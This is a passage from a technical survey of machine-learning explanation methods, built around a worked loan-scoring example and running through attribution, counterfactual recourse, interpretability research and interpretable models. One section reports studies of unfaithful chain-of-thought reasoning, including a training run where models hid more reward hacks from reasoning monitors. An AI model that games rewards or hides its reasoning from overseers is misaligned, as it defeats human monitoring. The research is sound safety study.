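LIME also draws its variations at random, typically 5,000 of them, so two runs can disagree. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this noise first and judges other differences between explanations against it. Any comparison involving LIME needs this baseline. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes several repairs, including DLIME, which replaces the random draws with clusters of data so that it gives the same answer every time, and OptiLIME, which searches for the width that best balances stability against fit. A surrogate can still be wrong even if it gives the same explanation on every run.

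Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear surrogate may fail if the model is strongly non-linear even near the case. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the variations and showing the result to the user. For model A with equal weights, the surrogate is off by 3.75 points on all eight combinations, so it gives the applicant 66.25 instead of 70. A reader who saw that error would at least know that the coefficients leave something out.

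### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method. It needs a trained model and a table of cases with known outcomes. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each person receives somebody else's value for that feature, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance of feature j = Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here yᵢ is the outcome for person i and L measures error. Breiman proposed the method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

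Suppose everyone the lender refuses would have defaulted and everyone else repays, so all of model A's decisions are correct. Shuffling income gives half the population a different value. People with high debt whose low income is replaced now score 25 or 35 and get a loan, which is a mistake. People without high debt who are given a low income score 30 or 40 and still correctly get a loan. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling debt also lowers it to 75%, and shuffling missed payments changes no decisions.

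An analyst without outcome data can instead measure the average absolute change in the score. For model A, this is 13.75 points for income, 11.25 for debt and 3.75 for missed payments. Missed payments have zero importance on the outcome-based measure, so anyone reporting "importance" should state which measure they used.

Like independent filling in SHAP, the shuffle creates artificial cases, since everyone whose income changes ends up with low income or high debt but not both. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be little more than a by-product of how it was fitted.

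Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters by simulating data from a linear formula with ten features. Five had the same true coefficient, and two of those five were strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose true coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly. They attribute the forests' error to trees filling empty regions of the data with averages of distant real cases. Moving a person into such a region can change the prediction a lot even if the feature is irrelevant.

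One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among people who are alike in other respects. Another is to remove the feature, train a new model and see how much accuracy drops. Both avoid most of the invented cases, but the loan example shows what they cost:

| What the analyst shuffles | Average change under A | Average change under B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 13.75 | 25 |
| Debt | 11.25 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 3.75 | 3.75 |
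| Income, among people with the same debt | 0 | 0 |
| Debt, among people with the same income | 0 | 0 |
| Income and debt together, as a pair | 25 | 25 |

People with the same debt also have the same income, so shuffling income among them changes nothing. Retraining without income would not hurt performance either, because debt carries the same information. A hurried reader who sees the two zeros might drop both features, and the model would lose nearly all its predictive power. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues more generally that conditional shuffling can badly understate the importance of correlated features.

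Shuffling I and D together, as in the last row of the table, creates no impossible people and gives the same result for both models. Hooker and Mentch regard removing or shuffling pairs and then retraining as the most reliable check they know for overlapping features. However, somebody has to decide which features belong together, and the result doesn't show how much a particular model relies on each one.

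Newer methods try to keep the convenience of shuffling while limiting the errors caused by invented cases. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test to detect when these cases have inflated a score. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) restricts the shuffle so that new cases stay closer to the data, and reports that this is much more accurate at identifying the variables that generated the data. The ordinary shuffle is still better for a validator who only wants to know whether the lender's model uses debt, because it gives debt a score of 0 under model B.

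### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Importance scores show how much a feature matters but not in which direction. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction moves as one feature changes. The analyst sets the feature to a chosen value for everyone in the data, leaves their other features alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to x)

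For model A, the plot shows an average risk of 20 when nobody has low income and 47.5 when everybody does. The actual averages are 12.5 for people without low income and 62.5 for people with it. The plot differs because half the cases behind each of its averages are imaginary: people with high debt and sufficient income in the first, and people with low income and no high debt in the second.

The average also hides the interaction. Low income adds 20 points of risk for half the population and 35 for the other half, so the plot shows an increase of 27.5 points that applies to nobody. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots avoid this by drawing a separate line for each person. They still use the imaginary cases, but an analyst can mark the part of each line that real data support.

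Comparing the average scores of real people with and without low income gives a difference of 50 points under both models. This comparison uses no invented people, but it mixes the effect of low income with the effects of everything correlated with it, including debt. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both inventing people and mixing effects.

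ALE works through small steps. Suppose the lender recorded income as an amount. The software would take the people who earn between £20,000 and £21,000, score each of them at both ends of that range with their own debts unchanged, and average the differences. It would do the same for every other range, then add up the averages from the lowest income upwards:

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, rest of xᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rest of xᵢ) ]

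The outer sum runs over the ranges up to the one that contains x, the inner sum runs over the nₖ people in range k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of that range. A final step shifts the curve so that its average is zero. Nobody's income moves by more than £1,000, so the altered cases stay close to real ones. Each person's debts are the same at both ends of the range, so the effect of debt cancels out unless it interacts with income.

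Apley tested this on 200 cases with two almost equal features. The outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. For a decision tree with 100 leaves, partial dependence gave badly distorted curves, while ALE came close to the true straight line and quadratic. Neural networks fitted to 50 new datasets gave a similar result. With 50 points on the curve, partial dependence for one feature also needs 25 times as many runs of the model as ALE.

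ALE fails on the loan example because the features have only two values. The smallest possible step is from 0 to 1, and for anyone in the population that step leads to a combination that doesn't occur. The average effect of the step is 35 points for people with low income, 20 for everyone else and 27.5 for the whole population, which is also the partial dependence result. Small steps help only if the data contain people at nearby values.

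Short ranges also contain few people, and *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) finds that ALE estimates are particularly sensitive to sample size. Strong interactions are a problem for both ALE and partial dependence. In Apley's example, a model multiplies two correlated features, and partial dependence gives a flat line for each while ALE gives a curve. Apley doubts that either method's single-feature plots mean much here and advises looking at the two features jointly. For model A, that would mean reporting all four scores for income and debt, which takes no more space than a plot.

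### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision, which an applicant can't learn from any of these averages. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to see the model's formula to understand this explanation.

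To find such a statement, the software searches for a new input x′ that is close to the original x and produces a target score y′:

minimise over x′: λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance from the real case. The software raises λ until the score is close enough. When only the decision matters, the task is simply to find the nearest input on the other side of the threshold. For the refused applicant, the candidates are few enough to list:

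| Change to the applicant's inputs | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70, refuse | 70, refuse |
| No missed payment | 60, refuse | 60, refuse |
| No high debt | 40, grant | 70, refuse |
| No low income | 35, grant | 20, grant |
| No low income and no high debt | 20, grant | 20, grant |

Under model A, either of two single changes reverses the decision, and they tie when ranked by the number of features changed. Whoever explains the decision has to choose which change to tell the applicant about, or report both. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be the most useful.

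The definition of distance implicitly determines many such choices. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's absolute change by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread, and adding up the results. This measure tends to favor explanations that change only a few features, which keeps them short. However, it fails for the loan population because three-quarters of the members have no missed payment, so the median absolute deviation of that feature is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Yes/no features need a different rule.

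A careless search can also return nonsensical values. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distance, the search gave race, which was coded 0 or 1, values such as 0.9 and −0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the weighted distance, the values were sensible and the search changed mainly the exam score. For Black students it also changed race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part. Similarly, "no high debt" reverses model A's decision without mentioning income, although income contributed to the refusal.

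### Changes that people can make

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) distinguish between whether a person can make the change a counterfactual requires (feasibility) and whether the result could realistically occur (plausibility). An applicant cannot undo a payment missed last year, for example, so that change is not feasible. Removing the high debt may be feasible, but it produces an applicant with low income and no high debt, a combination the lender has never seen. If the search allowed only combinations found in the population, the applicant would have to both raise their income and remove the debt. That is much harder, but it relies on a score that the lender can check against real borrowers.

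Sometimes no feasible change to the inputs would alter the decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) constructs a model in which applicants need a point for every changeable feature, and one unchangeable feature deducts more than a point, so anyone with that feature is refused whatever they do. A search that ignored feasibility would still return a change for such a person, but they could not make it.

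Karimi and colleagues point out that even a feasible counterfactual gives only the input values to reach, not the actions that would reach them. They describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, and a lender that requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and the applicant qualifies at $85,000. The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is two and a half times as large as necessary because it treats savings as fixed.

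Side effects can work against a person too. In another of their examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there, but the higher ground is colder, so the prediction may not improve. Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs, looking for the least demanding action that leads to approval after accounting for its effects on other features. This requires a causal model of how those features affect one another, and a lender will rarely have a reliable one.

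Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, partly because accurate ones are so hard to build and partly because they wanted to help people find errors in their data. Leaving them out is reasonable for that use. If the high debt on the applicant's file belongs to someone else, correcting the entry changes only that input, and model A's score falls to 40. The counterfactual is exact as a statement about the record, but it becomes doubtful when the lender offers it as advice about what the applicant should do.

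An applicant can also get a loan approved without becoming more likely to repay it. Moving a debt into a relative's name might change D from 1 to 0 and secure the loan under model A, even though the household still owes the same amount. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. If enough applicants follow such advice, debt stops predicting default and the lender has to change the model. The paper proposes designing the model and the advice together, so that the recommended changes also improve the true outcome.

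Model changes can also harm honest applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists a stable model among the assumptions that people easily overlook. Suppose the applicant spends a year clearing the debt because of model A's score of 40, but the lender switches to model B, which gave everyone in the old population the same scores as model A. The applicant returns with low income and a missed payment, scores 70 and is refused again. The original explanation was true, but it didn't guarantee approval later. A lender that wants people to act on an explanation would have to say how long it will honour it.

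The applicant's circumstances may also change during that year. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) criticise earlier methods for treating a person who reapplies as the same case with a few inputs changed. Their framework allows unobserved conditions, such as health or job security, to change between the two decisions. It estimates the effects of recourse from records of the same people before and after they acted, where such records exist. A lender could start collecting these records by following up with the applicants it advised.

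## Explaining deep networks through gradients and internal parts

Most of the methods described so far change a model's inputs and record its output. Explanations of a deep neural network can also use the numbers computed inside it. The network is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Anyone who has the network's files can read all of these numbers and calculate how sensitive the output is to each. The lender's developers would have this access, but an applicant or a lender that rents its model from another company wouldn't.

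### What to count as a part

The attributions in the loan example are readable because each feature means something. Suppose the lender instead used a network that reads a scan of the applicant's bank statement. The inputs would be pixels, and nobody would learn anything from an attribution of 0.02 points to one pixel. If the scan shifted by a few millimetres, that pixel would cover a different digit. Words are better units, but their meaning depends on the words around them. "Missed" counts against an applicant in "missed two payments" and in their favour in "never missed a payment".

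The numbers inside the network can also be hard to interpret. They come from units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple activation function to the sum. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, revisits a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An analyst who knew only that this neuron was active couldn't tell which of the two the network had detected.

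A network's architecture, the design of its layers, also limits which explanation methods an analyst can use. Attention weights exist only in networks with attention layers, and some heat maps need layers that keep track of position. Gradient methods need a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. A decision tree's output stays flat until an input crosses a split and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of the lender's decision to grant or refuse a loan, but not of the risk score. The choice of activation function, which computes a neuron's output from its input, can also affect how easily people interpret the neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of research at the AI company Anthropic, describes a new activation function that raised the share of neurons a person could quickly make sense of from 35% to 60%, though it may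 have made some of the remaining neurons harder to interpret.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. For the applicant under model A, the rates are 20 + 15D = 35 for low income, 15 + 15I = 30 for high debt and 10 for the missed payment. Multiplying each rate by the feature's distance from the reference applicant leaves it unchanged, because each distance is 1. The results match the effects of removing each problem alone, so they too add up to 75 instead of 60. In large networks, the gradient can also understate a feature's contribution. If a score levels off near its maximum, a small change in income no longer affects it, so income gets no credit even if it raised the score to that level.

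Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, follows the output all the way from the reference applicant x′ to the real applicant x. Every feature moves in step, so the position at time t is x′ + t(x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

df/dt = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side over the whole path gives f(x) − f(x′), the gap to explain. The right side has one term per feature, and integrating each term separately gives that feature's attribution:

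aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt

with the gradient taken at each point on the path. The attributions must therefore add up to the gap, a property that Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, call completeness. Shapley's efficiency axiom requires the same thing.

In the loan example, all three features equal t along the path. Income's rate is 20 + 15t, which averages 27.5. Debt's rate is 15 + 15t, which averages 22.5. The missed payment's rate is always 10. These averages are again the Shapley values. Under model B, the same calculation gives 50, 0 and 10.

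Any smooth route between the two applicants would satisfy completeness. A route that changes income first, then debt, then the missed payment gives 20, 30 and 10, and follows one of the six orderings that Shapley values average over. Integrated gradients takes the diagonal instead. The two methods agree whenever the formula is a sum of terms that each multiply different features, as 15ID does, but they can disagree if a feature is squared. Suppose a developer rewrites 15ID as 15ID². Debt is always 0 or 1, so D² equals D, and every applicant keeps the same score and the same Shapley values. But along the diagonal, this term now contributes 15t² to income's rate, which averages 5, and 30t² to debt's, which averages 10.

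| Calculation | Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant, model A | 35 | 30 | 10 | 75 |
| Integrated gradients, model A | 27.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients, with 15ID² for 15ID | 25 | 25 | 10 | 60 |
| Shapley values, either version | 27.5 | 22.5 | 10 | 60 |

The difference comes entirely from inputs that give "high debt" a fractional value such as one half, which no real applicant can have. A network trained only on zeros and ones may give any output for values between them. This makes integrated gradients a doubtful choice for yes/no features, though the problem is smaller for amounts such as income in pounds.

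Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a number of points. Butler and colleagues used 100 points, one at the far end of each step. For model A this would give 27.575, 22.575 and 10, and the total of 60.15 would reveal the small error. Completeness is a useful check on the arithmetic, but every path satisfies it, so it can't show that the division is the right one.

Butler and colleagues also apply the method twice, dividing each feature's attribution among the features again. Under model A, income's 27.5 points are split into 23.75 for income itself, 3.75 for income with debt and 0 for income with the missed payment. A nonzero cross term shows that two features interact, which the original attributions can't show. However, cross terms can understate the size of the interaction. The two for income and debt add up to only 7.5 points, and the other half of the 15-point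 interaction stays in the features' own terms.

A theorem in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness, gives zero to features the model ignores, and gives the sum of two models the sum of their attributions. The attributions from any such method must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the model's curvature limits the remainder. Methods that meet all these conditions will agree closely on a nearly linear model, so their agreement there is weak evidence that any of them is right.

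### Heat maps and the randomised network

Analysts usually display attributions for an image as a heat map, or saliency map. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, avoids the problem of single pixels by working at a late layer of a convolutional network, a type that scans images with small filters. This layer holds many coarse grids, each recording where one pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights grid Aₖ by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score over the grid's cells, and computes

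heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Suppose one grid has a value of 4 in its top left cell and a weight of 0.5, and another has 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −1. The top left of the heat map gets 2. The bottom right would get −3, but the formula replaces negative values with 0, so the map shows evidence for the class but not against it. The grids often have only 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, so a map can show that the network relied on the area around a dog's head, but not whether it relied on the ears, the fur or the collar.

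A convincing heat map may have little to do with what the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. A randomised network can't recognise anything, so a map that reflects what the network learned ought to change. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Those from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, stayed almost the same throughout because the method was largely tracing edges in the image. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that gradient times input also tends to pick out edges, and that the problem may extend to every method their theorem covers.

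Later work explained some of these failures and found faults in the test. Sixt and colleagues showed in 2020 that many methods with modified backward rules ignore the network's later layers, where it distinguishes one class from another. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the 2018 results came from the choice of image tasks rather than the methods. In 2023, Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising the top layers preserves strong signals from the lower ones, so even a good map may keep some of its shape. They also found that maps of random noise score well because they change every time. The test is therefore better for raising doubts about a method than for showing that it is sound.

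### Attention weights

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers pass information between words. For each word, an attention layer gives every available word j a weight αⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs Σ αⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from word j. The weights are unreliable as attributions because a word with 90% of the weight adds nothing if its vⱼ is zero, and because after the first layer each position already contains information from other words.

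Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often agree poorly with gradients, and that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that changing the weights case by case separates them from the model that learned them. Training whole models to make similar predictions with different weights was harder on some tasks. They also found that the learned weights helped a simpler model without its own attention layer. In their view, a prediction can have several valid explanations, so an alternative set of weights doesn't discredit the first.

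The reply makes a good case that attention weights carry information, but not that a reader can treat them as reasons for a prediction. If a lender's model put most of its attention on the word "overdraft", an analyst would still need to replace the word and rerun the model to find out whether it raised the score.

### Concepts, latents and circuits

Kim and colleagues proposed concept vectors in 2018 to explain a network's predictions through familiar concepts instead of pixels and neurons. Suppose a developer suspects that gambling affects the output of the network that processes bank statements. They collect statements with and without gambling, run both sets through the network, and record the activations (neuron outputs) of one layer. A simple classifier then finds the direction v that best separates the two sets of activations. For each refused applicant, the developer calculates whether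 moving the activations slightly along v would raise the risk score. The result is the fraction of refused applicants for whom it would, such as 0.9.

The developer should then repeat the procedure with random sets of statements, because some arbitrary directions also give high shares. The developer can also test the effect directly by shifting the activations a larger distance along v and running the rest of the network. Statements with gambling may also have low balances, so v may partly represent low balances, and neither check solves this problem. The method also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

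A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without being told what they are. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes it as a two-layer network with a penalty on the activity of its hidden layer. It takes the activations x of the original network, converts them into a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c

Training chooses W, V, b and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzⱼ. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Researchers usually call these entries "features", but the alternative term "latents" avoids confusion with the model's inputs. One early autoencoder decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

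For each word, the output is a short list of active latents with their strengths. People or other models label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it, and a label can be wrong. To test a label, researchers change the latent's value and let the network continue. Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* recalls that when Anthropic set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge artificially high, its model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the latent could affect what the model wrote. To find out whether it mattered in an ordinary answer, researchers have to switch it off and see whether the answer changes.

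Circuit tracing connects latents across layers. It uses transcoders, a variant of the autoencoder that learns to reproduce a layer's computation instead of just its activations. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) uses transcoders to replace both the attention layers and the ordinary layers of GPT-2, a small language model. The output is a graph for one prompt. Its arrows run from the input words through the active latents to the answer and show how much each contributes to the next.

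In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The resulting graph led from "Dallas" through latents for Texas, then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the Texas step, because the change was made in the original model and had the effect the graph predicted. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

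The intervention matters because a graph describes the stand-in network, which may compute the same answer differently from the original model. Connection strengths can also mislead, because a reader may take unused connections to be part of the model's reasoning. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note that many connections between latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of words because the latents they join were never active together.

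### Whether single neurons have meanings

Researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so store unrelated concepts in the same neurons, an idea called superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Functions that look unrelated often developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

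Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. That is a large concession, because "one main job" is a loose standard if an analyst can always find a story that links "iy" to "do it yourself". A better test is whether a description of the neuron predicts what it will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons to a second model, which distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this fairly easy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations guessed word by word from the description. This recovered 73% of the performance that such guesses could have restored.

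*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic fellowship project, examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to say "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Judged by their effect on the output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap tested their claims by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even an interpretable neuron is rarely the whole reason for an answer.

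*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and that they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This makes neurons useful to a developer without labelled data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoders do, and used gradients to trace circuits through the neurons directly, without a stand-in network.

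An explanation can involve only a small share of a model's neurons and still be long. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of a model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or word fragment rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The study didn't test whether 90% of neurons have one job. But even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 entries, and an analyst would still need a way to pick out the few that mattered.

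People may disagree partly because they look at different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a transformer compresses concepts together in the shared list of numbers that its layers read from and add to, not in its neurons. If so, both readable neurons and autoencoders are useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to decompose whole models to finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviour. The newer goal is more relevant to someone who must account for a prediction.

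### Reasons that a model writes itself

A language model can give reasons for its answer in plain words, but those reasons are more output from the same model and may leave out what actually affected the answer. Methods that examine gradients and internal parts may therefore still be needed, even though many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps, before they answer. For example, a lender could ask for a recommendation and get a readable paragraph about the applicant's income and debts that omits another factor that affected the recommendation.

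*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tested this with pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The paper tentatively attributes this to a built-in bias towards one answer, which the arguments never mention. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length. These results are for 2025 models. The test catches only contradictions, so a model could pass it and still leave out a reason for its answer.

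Another approach is to damage the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into the reasoning of 13 models on mathematics problems. Wrong arithmetic cut the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, so their answers depended on the text. Larger models lost much less. They may have noticed and corrected the error, or worked out the answer without relying on the written steps, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

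Training can make omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The concern is reward hacks, which score well in training without doing the task properly. According to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought hacking was declining. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

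More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Methods that examine a model's internals could then reveal reasoning that the text leaves out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique for identifying concepts a model is ready to put into words. The technique has uncovered reasoning that never appeared in the output.

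A lender can check a stated reason without examining the network's internal parts. Suppose a language model scores the applicant at 70 and its written explanation gives high debt as the cause. An analyst can remove the debt from the file and rerun the case, several times if the answers vary. If the score falls to 40, as under model A, the debt affected the score, but if it stays at 70, as under model B, the stated reason is false.

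## Interpretable models and what they cost in accuracy

A lender that uses model A can see from the formula whether debt mattered, without removing the debt and rerunning the case. Some researchers therefore advise lenders, hospitals and courts to use only interpretable models. The usual objection is that these models predict less well than opaque ones. The evidence differs between tables, images and text, and for tables it has changed a good deal since 2024.

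### Linear models, trees and additive models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. With hundreds of features the sum is too long to read, so analysts often use the lasso, which penalises the total size of the coefficients:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − b − Σ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the outcome for person i and b is a constant. The penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features in the formula. Model B is a sparse linear model in which debt has a coefficient of zero. Model A is not linear in its three features because of the term 15ID, but an analyst could add the product of I and D to the table as a fourth feature. Adding a product for every pair of features becomes unwieldy in larger tables, since 50 features form 1,225 pairs.

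Decision trees handle combinations without product terms. Most software builds a tree greedily: it picks the best first split, then the best split within each branch, and never goes back. Optimal sparse trees instead minimise a total over all possible trees:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

Suppose all eight combinations of the loan features are equally common and the tree must reproduce model A's decisions, with λ set to 0.02. A tree with one leaf that grants every loan is wrong in two of the eight cases, so its total is 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27. Splitting on income alone corrects neither mistake and raises the total to 0.29. Splitting on income and then on debt gives three leaves and no mistakes, for a total of 0.06. A greedy method that counted only mistakes would never make the first split. Common software uses a finer measure that does improve with that split, but it would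 not improve if the lender refused people with exactly one of the two problems.

Searching every possible decision tree is slow, so GOSDT rules out large groups of trees without building them and still proves that its final tree is the best one. When Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, its trees were much smaller than greedy ones but took about 100 times as long to train and predicted slightly less well.

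A generalized additive model replaces each coefficient of a linear model with a curve, called a shape function:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The effect of income could rise, level off and fall again, and one chart would still show all of it. *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) argues that such models are more accurate than linear ones because the curves can take any shape, and that people can interpret them easily because no two features interact. Later versions allow a few terms that each depend on two features and can be shown as a grid of colours. Model A has this form, with a constant of 10, single-feature terms 20I, 15D and 10M, and one pair term, 15ID.

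When the outcome is yes or no, such as default, the sum usually gives the log-odds, which a further formula turns into a probability. The terms still add up exactly, but they are harder to read. A term of 0.5 raises a probability of 50% by about 12 percentage points and a probability of 5% by about 3.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model in Microsoft's free InterpretML software. The software first divides each numerical feature into ranges and predicts the average outcome for everyone. It then fits a very small tree to the errors, using income alone, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to income's shape function. It does the same for debt with the remaining errors, then for the missed payment, and returns to income for another round. Each step is small, so the order of the features has little effect.

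After many rounds, the software freezes the single-feature terms and looks for pairs of features. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes the FAST method, which adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. The software also trains on several random samples of the data and averages the results, which smooths the curves. Because each tree uses only one feature or one pair, thousands of trees can be combined into one chart per term. To score an applicant, the software looks up one number in each chart and adds the numbers.

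If, for example, the EBM learns from model A's scores and all eight combinations are equally common, the average score is 36.25. People with low income average 50 and everyone else averages 22.5, so predicting 36.25 for everyone gives average errors of 13.75 and −13.75. If each step adds a tenth of the tree's output, the first step moves income's term to 1.375 for people with low income and −1.375 for the rest. The terms for debt and the missed payment then move by 1.125 and 0.5. After 50 rounds, all three terms are within 1% of their final values.

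The single-feature terms still leave an error of 3.75 points on every combination of income and debt. The score is too low for people with both low income and high debt, or with neither, and too high for people with only one of the two. Only a pair term for income and debt can correct this, so FAST selects that pair.

| Term | Value if yes | Value if no |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 13.75 | −13.75 |
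| High debt | 11.25 | −11.25 |
| Missed payment | 5 | −5 |
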